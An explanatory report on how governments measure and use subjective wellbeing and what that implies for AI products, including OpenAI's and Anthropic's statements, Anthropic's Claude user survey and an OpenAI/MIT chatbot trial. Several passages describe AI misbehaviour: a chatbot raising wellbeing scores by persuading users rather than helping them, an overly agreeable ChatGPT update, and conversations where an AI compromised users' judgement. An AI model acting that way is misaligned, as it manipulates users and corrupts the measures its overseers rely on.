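# Wellbeing measures as objectives for AI products: what government experience shows

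## What is subjective wellbeing, and how do governments measure it?

Subjective wellbeing is how people judge and feel about their own lives, as they report it in surveys. Most rich countries now measure it in official surveys, usually with a handful of questions that people answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and some governments use the answers to judge policy. Companies that build AI products, such as chatbots, have begun to ask whether their products leave users better off. They could use the governments' questions to find out, but they would face the same problems that governments do. They would also face a new one, because a chatbot talks at length with the people being surveyed and could influence their answers.

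The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, sets statistical standards for its members. Its *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) treats subjective wellbeing as one part of wellbeing, alongside income, health, safety, the environment and more. The OECD counts only people's judgements and feelings about their own lives as subjective wellbeing, so it leaves out other perceptions and self-reports, such as trust in government and reported income.

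### Three components and their questions

The OECD divides subjective wellbeing into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia.

Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life or some part of it. The most common form is life satisfaction, a person's overall rating of their life. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) measures it with the question "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", answered on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). The OECD includes "these days" so that respondents judge how their life is going rather than report their mood that afternoon.

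The main alternative to the satisfaction question is the Cantril ladder. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 ("the best possible life for you") and say which step they stand on. The World Happiness Report bases its annual ranking of countries on this question alone. The polling company Gallup has collected the data since 2005, from about 1,000 people a year in most countries. The ladder and the satisfaction question are similar but not interchangeable. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) cites evidence that answers on the ladder may be more sensitive to power and wealth.

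Affect means feelings over a short period, typically the day before the survey. The period is short because people can recall episodes from yesterday. When asked about a longer period, they rely on general beliefs about how they usually feel, as the psychologist Richard Lucas (2018) explains in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*. Surveys ask about good and bad feelings separately because people can have plenty of both in one day. Researchers with more money prompt people by phone at irregular times, or have them split the previous day into episodes and rate each one.

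Eudaimonia is the part of subjective wellbeing that concerns meaning, purpose and functioning well. The standard way to measure it is to ask people how worthwhile they feel the things they do in life are. This question does not translate well. After a European survey used it in 2013, statisticians found that respondents in some languages understood it as a question about their achievements, or about the futility of what they did.

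The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) covers all three components with four questions, which the Government Statistical Service's *Personal wellbeing harmonised standard* (2020) sets out for other surveys to copy. Each has a scale from 0 to 10:

- life satisfaction: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?"
- eudaimonia: to what extent people feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile"
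- positive affect: "Overall, how happy did you feel yesterday?"
- negative affect: "overall, how anxious did you feel yesterday?"

The questions take an interviewer about a minute and a half. The anxiety question comes with extra guidance because some respondents in 2013 testing gave a high number when they meant that their anxiety was low.

### How the questions entered official statistics

Economists took up subjective wellbeing because of a puzzle about income and happiness. *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (Easterlin, 1974) compared thirty surveys from nineteen countries, dating from 1946 to 1970. In every survey, the highest status group was happier on average than the lowest. Yet in the United States, the only country for which Easterlin could follow happiness over time, happiness had not systematically risen with income. Easterlin suggested that this was because people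 compare themselves with others, so when everyone's income rises, no one gains relative to the rest. According to *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025), richer people and richer nations are generally happier at any given time, but happiness does not trend upward as incomes grow.

Researchers broadly accept the comparison at a single moment but still dispute the one across time. O'Connor, who defends the paradox, reports an analysis of up to 123 countries in which even the largest estimate implies that growth would have to be one percentage point higher every year for about a century to raise average happiness by one point. O'Connor attributes many of the contrary findings to short-run data, which mostly reflect people becoming less happy in recessions and happier in recoveries. Possible explanations for the paradox include adaptation (people's wellbeing returns towards its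 earlier level after their circumstances change), damage that growth does to the environment or to social trust, and rescaling (people change what they mean by a given number over time).

Whichever explanation is right, a government cannot tell from GDP alone how its citizens think their lives are going. The French president Nicolas Sarkozy took up this concern when he asked a commission under the economist Joseph Stiglitz to propose new indicators of economic performance and social progress. Its 22 experts included Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, and it reported on 14 September 2009, according to Eurofound's *Launch of Stiglitz report on economic performance and social progress* (2010). In Recommendation 10, reproduced in ESDN's *Stiglitz Sen Fitoussi Commission Recommendations*, the commission called on statistical offices to include questions about people's "life evaluations, hedonic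 experiences and priorities" in their own surveys.

Britain's statisticians launched a programme on national wellbeing in November 2010, and by April 2011 the ONS had added the four questions to its Annual Population Survey. Most other countries had no agreed wording to adopt until the OECD published its *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* in 2013. Few member states collected such data at the time, but ten years later 89% of them included life satisfaction in official statistics, and over 80% collected it every year. *Subjective well-being measurement* (Mahoney, 2023), a stocktake for the OECD, found that countries had converged on a standard life satisfaction question but still measured affect and eudaimonia in different ways. Only seven countries regularly asked the recommended question about worthwhile activities.

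The second edition of the Guidelines, from 2025, responds largely by cutting the core set from five questions to three, which take about 60 seconds: life satisfaction, the worthwhile question, and average pain over the past seven days. It drops three questions from the core on how happy, worried or depressed people felt yesterday. The OECD (2025) still considers those questions valid, but any one person's yesterday may have been unusual, so the answers mean little without a sample of at least 2,000 people, and preferably 5,000. That is too expensive for many surveys. No single question can sum up affect, and the OECD offers pain only as one well-tested example of it. A country that adopts only the core will therefore have data on pain but not on how happy, worried or depressed people felt the day before.

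The OECD has also trimmed the longer optional modules that supplement the core. The new edition recommends a single question for each concept, where the 2013 edition offered several tools. The OECD (2025) also describes an experimental module on relational aspects of wellbeing: balance and harmony in one's life, a connection to future generations, and an emotional tie to the natural world. This module responds to a complaint that the standard questions rely on Western European and North American research.

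### Do the answers carry information?

Wellbeing surveys would be useless if people picked their answers at random. One check is to ask the same people the same question twice, with a gap too short for their lives to have changed much. *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures* (Krueger and Schkade, 2007) reports the results of doing this with 229 employed women in Texas, two weeks apart. Their life satisfaction answers correlated at 0.59, and their net affect (positive feelings minus negative ones over the day) correlated at 0.64. Household income correlated at 0.96.

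If the errors on the two occasions are independent and equally large, this correlation estimates the reliability of the measure, the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

That reading probably overstates the noise in the life satisfaction answers, putting it at about two fifths of the variation. Krueger and Schkade's question had only four possible answers, and some of what looks like noise is a real but passing change in how someone's life is going. *Estimating the reliability of single-item life satisfaction measures* (Lucas and Donnellan, 2012) used four national panels with over 68,000 people to separate passing changes from random error, and its reliability estimates rose by 16% on average. Lucas's later review gives a typical reliability of 0.67 to 0.75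 for a single question. Still, in one study that Lucas describes, people answered the same question at the start and end of an hour-long interview, and the two answers correlated at only 0.62. Scales that add up several questions are usually more reliable, because errors in the individual answers partly cancel.

A drop from 7 to 6 in one person's rating may be only random error. Averages are more reliable because independent errors tend to cancel out as the sample grows. In the mean of 10,000 answers, the typical error is a hundredth of what it is in one answer. Krueger and Schkade therefore judge the measures good enough for much of the research that compares groups. However, a larger sample does not reduce an error that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction. In the Annual Population Survey, for example, people seem to give higher ratings over the telephone than to an interviewer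 in their home, and surveying more people in the same way would not remove that difference.

A measure can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. Nobody can observe an inner state directly, so researchers have to test validity indirectly. One way is to compare people's ratings of their own wellbeing with ratings by their friends and relatives. Lucas reports that across many studies the two correlate at 0.42, which is well above chance but well short of full agreement.

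People's later actions provide more persuasive evidence. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, used some 700,000 observations from long-running surveys in Germany, the UK and Australia. They tested whether satisfaction with one's home, partner, job or health in one year predicted moving house, separating, changing jobs or going to hospital the next. The lower the satisfaction, the more likely the action, and the relationship was close to a straight line. In nine of twelve comparisons, the single satisfaction score predicted the action better than a set of variables such as income, education and marital status. The margin was often tiny (for moving house in Germany, the score explained 9.1% of the variation and the other variables 8.9%), and the scores concerned parts of life, not life as a whole. Still, a number that people apparently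 make up on the spot could hardly predict their actions this well unless it contained some real information.

Studies that the OECD cites also link life satisfaction and a sense of purpose with later physical and mental health, and a weaker sense of meaning with chronic illness four years later. Whether wellbeing affects health is harder to establish, because illness also makes people unhappy. Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys in which nobody was trying to raise the scores.

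### The reporting function

A short formula helps to keep the difficulties apart:

report = f(inner state) + error

The inner state is how the person's life seems or feels to them. The reporting function, f, is how they turn that state into a number on the scale. The error is anything else that affects the answer that day. Psychologists have found effects from the weather, the order of the questions, and even finding a dime just before filling in the form. Krueger and Schkade's calculation is the simplest case, in which f leaves the inner state unchanged and the error is pure noise. For the British respondents who gave a high anxiety score to mean that they were calm, f reversed the scale.

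The main difficulties with these measures all concern the reporting function f, the error, or someone's power to alter them. When a person's circumstances change and their score later drifts back to its old level, their inner state may have recovered, or f may have shifted. The function may also differ between people and between speakers of different languages, so the same inner state can produce different scores. It may also be nonlinear, in which case a step from 4 to 5 represents a different change in wellbeing than a step from 8 to 9. Finally, anyone who gains from a high score can raise it without improving the inner state, for example by choosing a good moment to ask or hinting at the answer they want.

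An AI product has unusual power to change how people rate their lives without improving them. Suppose that a chatbot's users rate their lives at 7.0 on average before an update and 7.2 after it. Their lives may have improved, but the new version may instead have persuaded them to rate the same life more highly, or the survey may now appear at the end of a pleasant conversation. The scores alone would not show which of these happened. An ONS interviewer, who spends only ninety seconds on the subject, has little chance to change how people use the scale.

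### Four uses of a measure

How much harm a faulty f or a biased error can do depends on how people use the number. In research, analysts look for what correlates with wellbeing, and a mistake produces a wrong finding that other researchers can correct. In monitoring, an office tracks the score over time to spot problems, much as the OECD recommends that governments do. A distorted score will mislead the office, but monitoring does not itself make the distortion grow.

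That changes once people use the score to make decisions. A company choosing between versions of a product can show each to a random group of users and keep the one with the higher score. Governments do something similar when they compare policies by their effect on life satisfaction. The UK has a unit for this, the WELLBY, which is one point on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Every such choice favours whatever raised the reported score, however it did so, and a company may make hundreds of these choices. In training, the score is used to change the model itself. An automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the model so that behaviour which received high scores becomes more likely, and nobody has to know why it received them.

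A product objective is the quantity a company trains a system on, or uses to choose between versions of it. A wellbeing score used only for research or monitoring is not a product objective. Governments have decades of experience using wellbeing scores for research and monitoring, and some experience using them to choose between policies, but almost no experience training systems on them.

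## What have governments done with the results?

Governments can publish wellbeing scores without committing to act on them. Some have gone further and written wellbeing into their laws or budgets, and the UK has given it a monetary value so that officials can weigh it against financial costs. The further a government goes in using wellbeing to make decisions, the more it needs to know what causes wellbeing, and good evidence on that is scarce.

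### Monitoring

To monitor wellbeing, the UK's ONS samples more than 300,000 adults a year, according to HM Treasury's guide for officials, *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021). That is enough to identify small groups, such as the roughly 1% of people in 2014–16 who scored badly on all four wellbeing questions. They were more likely than others to be in bad health, out of work or without anyone to rely on. A department can use such results to decide where to look for need, though the survey misses people in care homes and prisons.

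The department cannot tell from the results which of these circumstances to change. Renters are also more likely to have very low scores, but the Treasury suspects that insecure or poor housing is the real cause. If so, helping tenants to buy poor housing would do little for them.

The ONS tracks national wellbeing across ten areas. Personal wellbeing is one of them, and some of the others include objective figures such as crime rates. The ONS does not combine the areas into one number, so British ministers have no single official score to raise.

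### Frameworks and legal duties

In Wales, the Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to set objectives that contribute to seven national goals, including a healthier Wales and a more equal one, and to take all reasonable steps to meet those objectives. A commissioner can review their work and make recommendations but cannot overturn their decisions. The Act covers economic, social, environmental and cultural wellbeing, so a council can comply without knowing how satisfied its residents are with their lives.

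Bhutan comes closer to having a single score. Its 2008 constitution directs the state to promote the conditions for Gross National Happiness, and researchers there calculate an index from a survey with 33 indicators in nine domains, such as health, time use and culture. They set a threshold for each indicator and count a person as happy if that person reaches the threshold on about two thirds of the indicators, by weight. Then:

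index = 1 − (share of people not yet happy × average share of indicators on which those people fall short)

If half the population counted as not yet happy, and those people fell short on an average of 40% of the indicators, the index would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Life satisfaction is one of the 33 indicators, so someone who is very satisfied with life can still count as not yet happy. A government that maximised this index would be pursuing the researchers' idea of a good life at least as much as the citizens' own.

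### New Zealand's wellbeing budgets

Under a 2019 bill, New Zealand's government had to report each year in the Budget on its wellbeing objectives, and the Treasury had to report periodically on the state of wellbeing in the country. The New Zealand Treasury (2019) justified this by saying that economic and fiscal indicators gave only limited information about the country's progress. Ministers had to state their objectives, but they did not have to show that life satisfaction had risen or that they had chosen the spending that would raise it most.

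A later New Zealand government repealed both duties through the *Public Finance Amendment Act 2026*, which came into force on 1 July 2026. The New Zealand Initiative, a think tank, had supported the repeal, partly because it wanted the Treasury to concentrate on its core work. The New Zealand Council of Christian Social Services opposed it in a submission, citing the Treasury's own view that wellbeing analysis is economics done well (NZCCSS, 2025). Waatea News' *Beyond the Bottom Line* reports that the government must still set out broad strategic priorities before each Budget, and a future government could choose to express them in terms of wellbeing.

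New Zealand's repeal of its wellbeing duty shows that a new government can easily drop such a duty, but it is weak evidence on whether the duty improved spending. The Treasury's disclosure statement for the repeal, *Public Finance Amendment Bill*, reports that no published review or evaluation informed the repeal, although the Treasury had prepared a regulatory impact statement.

### How the UK prices wellbeing

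British officials follow a manual called the Green Book when they compare ways of spending public money. It recommends cost-benefit analysis, in which they add up costs and benefits in pounds, including benefits that have no market price. They can ask people what they would pay for such a benefit, or infer a price from behaviour, for example from how much more houses cost near a park. Both methods assume that people can predict what will be good for them, and often they cannot. The 2021 guidance therefore offers another method, for cases where the evidence is strong enough:

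1. Estimate how much the policy changes life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale.
2. Multiply by the number of people affected and by how many years the effect lasts. The result is a number of WELLBYs. An effect that lasts six months counts for half.
3. Multiply by £13,000, the standard value of a WELLBY in 2019 prices.

The £13,000 is the midpoint of two estimates, rounded to £10,000 and £16,000. The lower one comes from health policy. The Treasury values a year of life in full health at £60,000 in 2014 prices, or £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems rate their satisfaction at about 8, and the Treasury assumes that a life rated 1 is about as bad as being dead. A year of full health is then worth seven points, and each point is worth:

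£70,158 / (8 − 1) = £10,023

The 1 in this formula is a judgement call. A small British study found that people are indifferent between living and dying at a rating of about 2. The Treasury thought this might be too high, because many more people give a rating of 2 or below than take their own lives. Using 2 would raise the value of a point to £11,693, and using 0 would lower it to £8,770.

The higher estimate comes from income. It assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra £1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. The Treasury takes a coefficient of 1.96 from the economist Daniel Fujiwara. For someone on average earnings of £30,673, each extra pound then raises satisfaction by 1.96 / 30,673 points. A whole point is therefore worth:

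£30,673 / 1.96 = £15,649

This estimate depends heavily on the coefficient. MacLennan and Stead's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021), a background paper for the guidance, lists candidates from 0.35 to 1.96 and notes that 0.35 to 0.50 is considered the most robust estimate of income's long-run causal effect. A lower coefficient means that extra income raises satisfaction less, so a point of satisfaction is worth more money. A coefficient of 0.35 would make a WELLBY worth about £80,000, which is more than the Treasury's value for a year of life.

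MacLennan and Stead consider such values implausible and inconsistent with the government's other figures. They also doubt that studies of large lottery wins measure what cost-benefit analysis needs. A finance ministry can reasonably want consistency, but this makes the £13,000 partly a convention, and MacLennan and Stead accept that it may be too low.

The official value has not changed since 2021. In the February 2026 edition, the UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, the government kept the WELLBY and referred officials to the existing guidance for its value. An MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, in June whether she planned to update that guidance. Her reply, in Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026), contained no new figure. The value in force is therefore still £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. Officials have to convert it to the prices of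 the year they are working in:

value now = £13,000 × (price level now / price level in 2019) × (real GDP per head now / real GDP per head in 2019)^1.3

The exponent reflects how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If prices had risen by 25% since 2019 and real GDP per head had stayed the same, a WELLBY would now be worth £16,250.

### A worked example

Suppose a programme raises the life satisfaction of 2,000 people by 0.3 points for one year. It yields 0.3 × 2,000 × 1 = 600 WELLBYs, worth £7.8 million at £13,000 each. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time, still in 2019 prices.

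| Change | WELLBYs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | £7.8 million |
| Low official price (£10,000) | 600 | £6.0 million |
| High official price (£16,000) | 600 | £9.6 million |
| Price of £80,000 | 600 | £48 million |
| Effect of 0.1 points | 200 | £2.6 million |
| Effect lasts three months | 150 | £1.95 million |
| Effect lasts five years | 3,000 | £37.9 million |

The five-year figure includes the Treasury's discount of 1.5% a year for benefits that arrive later.

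Using the top or bottom of the official price range changes the result by only 23%. Uncertainty about the effect's size and duration can easily matter more. If a trial found an effect of 0.3 but could not rule out anything between 0.1 and 0.5, the value would range from £2.6 million to £13 million even with the price held fixed. Duration may be harder to estimate, because when an evaluation stops after a year, analysts have to guess how long the effect lasts beyond that.

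If the programme cost £5 million, it would break even at an effect of about 0.19 points. An official who trusted the estimate of 0.3 points would approve it, but if the true effect were 40% smaller, at 0.18 points, the programme would cost slightly more than its benefits were worth.

Officials need to know what a WELLBY is worth in pounds only when they compare wellbeing with something else. When wellbeing is the only benefit that matters, they can compare options by their cost per WELLBY. In one of the HM Treasury illustrations, eight weeks of support for patients costs £2,000 per person and yields 0.63 WELLBYs, while a group programme costs £550 and yields 0.55. The support costs about £3,200 per WELLBY and the group programme £1,000, so the group programme is better value whatever a WELLBY is worth in pounds. Both kinds of comparison still assume that a point means the same amount of wellbeing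 for everyone, and trade-offs between people may be wrong if it doesn't.

### Correlates and causes

The calculation is easy once someone has estimated a programme's effect, but that estimate is usually the weakest part. Wellbeing surveys produce many correlations. For instance, people with jobs, friends and good health are more satisfied with their lives. But satisfied people may also find it easier to get jobs and make friends, and something else, such as a secure childhood, may contribute to all of these. If officials calculate a programme's monetary value from a correlation as if it were an effect, they may fund programmes that don't improve wellbeing.

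HM Treasury has most confidence in randomised trials and in natural experiments, such as lottery wins, where chance decides who is affected. It acknowledges that few such studies of wellbeing exist. Without them, officials must rely on statistical adjustments and on whether the result is plausible given other research.

The Treasury's list of effects shows that the evidence is uneven. The Treasury has high confidence in the effect of unemployment, which lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points in the British data. Part of the evidence comes from plant closures, which put people out of work whatever their temperament. At £13,000 a point, the loss is worth £5,980 a year, on top of the lost wages. The difference between moderate and mild loneliness is larger, at 0.7 points or £9,100 a year, but the Treasury describes the causality as "unclear". An official who looked only at the values would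 therefore give more weight to the less certain effect.

For the water company Anglian Water, researchers used the method to estimate the cost of flooding to households, matching ONS survey answers with records of real floods. Using their results, the Treasury puts the cost of sewage flooding inside a home at £145,220 per property. Asking customers what they would pay to reduce the risk of such a flood gave a figure of £101,500. For sewage flooding outside the home, the two figures were £16,375 and £7,200. The gap may arise because the customers were answering a hypothetical question, but the researchers could not rule out that something else about the flooded households had lowered their satisfaction.

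Even a sound estimate of how an outcome affects wellbeing may not be enough to value a programme. In one evaluation, the Scottish Government used survey evidence that people who move into work become more satisfied, even after controlling for income, and put a WELLBY value on the difference. To credit that value to an employment programme, analysts also need to know how many participants found work because of it, since some would have found jobs anyway.

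Life satisfaction is also a poor measure of small changes. The Treasury has little confidence in estimates of the effect of a few extra trips to the cinema, for example, and almost none in very small trials of trivial interventions with noisy measures. Most updates to an AI product probably have effects closer in size to a cinema trip than to losing a job. Changes in mood are easier to detect. A review of 32 randomised studies with over 2,000 participants found that contact with nature moderately increased good feelings and slightly reduced bad ones. But the Treasury has no standard way to put a monetary value on changes in mood, so these results cannot go directly into a WELLBY calculation.

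### Have the measures changed decisions?

There is good evidence that officials use the measures, but much less evidence that the measures have changed what governments do. British departments have applied the WELLBY widely, according to the OECD's *The WELLBY Well-being Valuation Method in the United Kingdom* (2025). The OECD's main example is Levelling Up, the government's 2022 strategy for reducing regional inequality. The strategy valued raising satisfaction in the least satisfied quarter of places to the national average at between £57 billion and £92 billion.

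Dividing those figures by £10,000 and £16,000 respectively gives about 5.7 million WELLBYs in each case, so the range appears to reflect only uncertainty about the monetary value of a WELLBY. The estimate shows how much closing the gap would be worth, but not whether any policy would close it. The OECD does not name any project that went ahead, or that ministers dropped, because of a WELLBY calculation.

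Wellbeing research has more plausibly influenced governments' goals. HM Treasury says wellbeing evidence informed a national strategy on loneliness and a 2018 employment plan that treated the quality of jobs as equally important to their number. But a government could have noticed lonely people and bad jobs without a satisfaction survey, so it is hard to know how much the research added.

The UK also had an organisation to turn the data into advice, the What Works Centre for Wellbeing, which opened in 2014 and closed on 30 April 2024. Its *Statement of closure* (2023) explains that the centre's original grants had shrunk and then ended, and that it could not find another long-term funder. No department was responsible for wellbeing: "when it's everyone's job, it's no one's responsibility." In the centre's press release, *What Works Wellbeing to close after almost a decade* (2023), four supporters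 in the House of Lords, including the economist Richard Layard, complained of funders' "lack of appetite".

One of the centre's founding trustees gave a mixed verdict in NPC's *In praise of the defunct What Works Centre for Wellbeing* (2024). The trustee, a former Treasury official, was "astonished and delighted" that wellbeing had entered the Green Book, and gave the centre much of the credit. But the government had lost interest after David Cameron's time as prime minister. The trustee had also set a test at the start: would a politician ever defend a policy that reduced incomes on the ground that it improved wellbeing? By 2024 no British politician had done so. (The trustee also thinks it dangerous to convert wellbeing into money at all.)

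This test is demanding, and a measure can be useful without passing it, for example by helping officials choose between two designs for the same service. But the test separates governments that consult wellbeing data, such as the UK, from governments that put wellbeing first. A government that wanted to maximise life satisfaction would compare all its spending by cost per WELLBY and move money from the programmes where that cost is highest to those where it is lowest. MacLennan and Stead considered making life satisfaction the common measure for decisions across government, as some economists have proposed, but recommended fitting it into ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

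The UK government's 2026 rules forbid officials to use a summary measure of social value to compare proposals with different objectives. The government also tells them not to reject a project merely because its ratio of benefits to costs is below a threshold. They have to consider risks, benefits without a price, and who gains and who loses. People disagree about whether one overall goal would be better than this kind of judgement.

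Few governments have tried to maximise a wellbeing score; they have mostly used wellbeing measures for monitoring and appraisal. An AI company can learn a good deal from their experience about how to ask about wellbeing and how hard it is to find causes, but much less about training on the answers. A British official can reject an implausible WELLBY estimate, whereas an automatic training procedure would act on it. However, a company could do better than governments at finding causes, because it can run randomised trials far more easily.

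## What do AI companies measure, and what can their studies show?

AI companies could easily run randomised trials of how their products affect wellbeing, but OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly published statements of their aims and surveys of existing users. The few trials that exist are probably too small to detect the effects of a typical product update.

### What the companies say they want

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

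Task completion and return visits are proxies, measurable stand-ins for the outcome the company cares about. Return visits are a rather poor proxy for wellbeing because people also return out of habit. OpenAI argues that its goals match its users' because people whom ChatGPT helps will want to subscribe. That is plausible for someone who uses it to draft contracts, but a lonely person could come back every evening for a year and still be just as lonely.

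Task completion can mislead too, because a user may get help with an angry message to a relative, send it, and regret it a week later. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, searched 1.5 million conversations for signs of an AI shaping a person's beliefs, values or actions so much that their own judgement is fundamentally compromised. It found severe potential for this in one to ten of every 10,000 conversations, and the rate varied by subject. Users tended to view the potentially harmful exchanges favourably, so end-of-chat ratings would miss many of them.

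OpenAI wrote its 2025 statement after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. The company said it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. It did not say how much weight it gives task completion or return visits when it trains a model or decides on a launch, so outsiders can't tell whether these stated aims are also product objectives. Neither measures how satisfied people are with their lives.

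OpenAI's later work concentrates on users in distress. According to *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company now simulates long conversations about mental health to find out where its models respond badly. Such a test could serve as a guardrail, a measure that can block or flag a change but that nobody tries to maximise. The company had a legal interest in the subject as well as a humane one, because a court had just combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

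Anthropic has written that it wants to avoid AI systems that exploit people's emotions "to increase engagement or revenue", whether because of their training or their makers' business incentives. In *Societal Impacts*, the company says it uses findings about Claude's effects on people to change the model's behaviour, write new evaluations and improve its products. This makes wellbeing research one input into design, but it does not show that Anthropic trains Claude to raise a wellbeing score.

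### Anthropic's survey of Claude users

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use*, published on 2 December 2026, is one of the most direct attempts by a company to ask users how their lives are going. Its main conclusion was that people's wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used Claude.

Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September (Faisal, *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users*, 2026). The survey covered life satisfaction, capability (how able people feel), self-knowledge (how well they understand their own thoughts and decisions) and relationships. Researchers matched the answers to records of how respondents had used Claude and interviewed some of them about their skills and relationships.

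Just under 70% of respondents said their lives were going well or very well. That is close to the figure for the general public, but it does not show that Claude leaves satisfaction unchanged. The respondents were active, paying users, according to *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). People who pay for an AI subscription are probably richer than average, and richer people tend to be more satisfied with their lives.

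Anthropic also asked whether people used AI deliberately and felt in control of their use, which it calls intentionality. Of the respondents, 86% said that using AI was a considered choice, and 76% felt in control of how much they used it. But 38% sometimes used it out of habit, which is a reason not to treat every return visit as a sign of usefulness. People with higher intentionality tended to score higher on all four wellbeing measures, with correlations of 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which here is about 13% for self-knowledge and 3% for life satisfaction.

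Minutes of use, active days, number of conversations and length of time as a user had almost no relationship with any of the four measures. Even the heaviest 1% of users did not have clearly lower wellbeing, though that group was small. Use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a weak positive link with life satisfaction and capability. Higher incomes could explain some of that link.

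These two sets of correlations are hard to compare. Intentionality and wellbeing come from the same questionnaire, and some people choose high numbers whatever the question. Those people will appear both deliberate and happy, which creates a correlation even if deliberate use has nothing to do with happiness. The amount of use comes from Claude's records, so answering habits can't inflate its correlations in the same way.

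Anthropic's researchers tried to correct for people who rate everything highly. The links with self-knowledge and relationships stayed fairly clear, but those with capability and life satisfaction weakened, according to *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a detailed summary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The evidence is therefore weakest for life satisfaction, the measure governments use most.

Random error has the opposite effect, because it makes correlations look smaller than they are:

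observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Anthropic wrote its own questions. Ifeng gives their internal consistency, a common estimate of reliability, as 0.60 to 0.69. If two measures each had a reliability of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.55 would appear as 0.36. Measurement error may therefore hide part of the relationship, while answering habits may exaggerate it. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

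These findings don't show what causes what. Anthropic suggests that people who know what they want may find it easier to decide when to use AI, and that people who feel cut off from others may open a chatbot when they could have asked a friend. In both explanations, wellbeing affects AI use, so encouraging people to use Claude more deliberately might not improve their wellbeing. The cause is also unclear for another finding, that people who felt most strongly that they had to put up with AI rated their life satisfaction almost a point lower on a five-point scale. Someone who is miserable at work may feel resigned about many things, including AI.

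### The fall in capability

Between March and September, average capability fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 among the people who answered both surveys. The other three measures did not change significantly. Within the capability score, people's sense that they were building new knowledge and skills fell most, by 0.12 points. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, capability fell by 0.27 points.

Only 28% of the original group answered the second survey. Both averages come from the same 624 people, so more confident users leaving the sample can't explain the fall. But the other 72% may have fared better or worse.

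The more serious problem is that Anthropic had no comparison group of people who don't use Claude. Many young people start a course or a job in September, and a few weeks among more experienced colleagues could make them feel less capable. Anthropic found no sign that changes in how much people used Claude explained the fall. This is some evidence against Claude as the cause, but the way people use Claude could also affect them, and many of them may use other AI products.

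Better questions might have partly made up for the missing comparison group. According to Faisal, Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers University, told Al Jazeera that using validated measures would have been "fairly easy". If Anthropic had copied its questions word for word from a large national survey, it could have checked whether other people of the same age also felt worse that September.

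People's ratings of their own capability may also fail to reflect lost skills. Of the 535 people who discussed their skills in the interviews, 80% said they had gained or improved a skill, and 15% said a skill had declined. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 25% reported a decline, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. Yet people who reported a decline did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. Anthropic suggests that people may have begun to count the AI's abilities as their own. A programmer who has forgotten how to write a function by hand can still deliver the program with Claude's help, and may rate their capability with that help in mind.

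If so, the product has changed the reporting function, the way people turn an inner state into a score. In the interviews, 69% of the descriptions of new skills involved relying on AI. A rise in the capability score could mean that people had learned something, or only that they expected to have the AI when they needed it. Anthropic did not test what people could do without the AI, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

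Outsiders also have to trust a company's account of its own product. The Stetson University psychologist Christopher Ferguson pointed out this conflict of interest, though he also thought the results fitted what he had seen himself. Anthropic acknowledges that AI labs often choose the questions their published analyses address. As a step towards independent checks, it set up a pilot in which three outside institutions designed and ran their own studies of Claude usage data. Usage data can show what people do with Claude, but not how satisfied those people are with their lives.

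It is also hard to establish causes from independent observational studies. Faisal mentions a Harvard-led study in which daily AI users were 30% more likely to have moderate depression. Depressed people may turn to AI more often, and Anthropic's study covered different people, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict. More surveys of this kind would not resolve the disagreement.

### What randomised trials have found

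OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest trials of chatbot use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 981 people to nine groups and asked them to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The groups combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, impersonal or whatever the participant liked). The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it. They did not report life satisfaction as a main outcome.

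The differences between groups were small. After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, the neutral voice lowered loneliness by 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4 relative to text, and the expressive voice lowered it by 0.03. Personal conversations raised loneliness by 0.03 points compared with open-ended ones, but lowered emotional dependence by 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 5. A company that looked at only one of these outcomes would therefore have discouraged or encouraged personal conversations depending on which one it chose.

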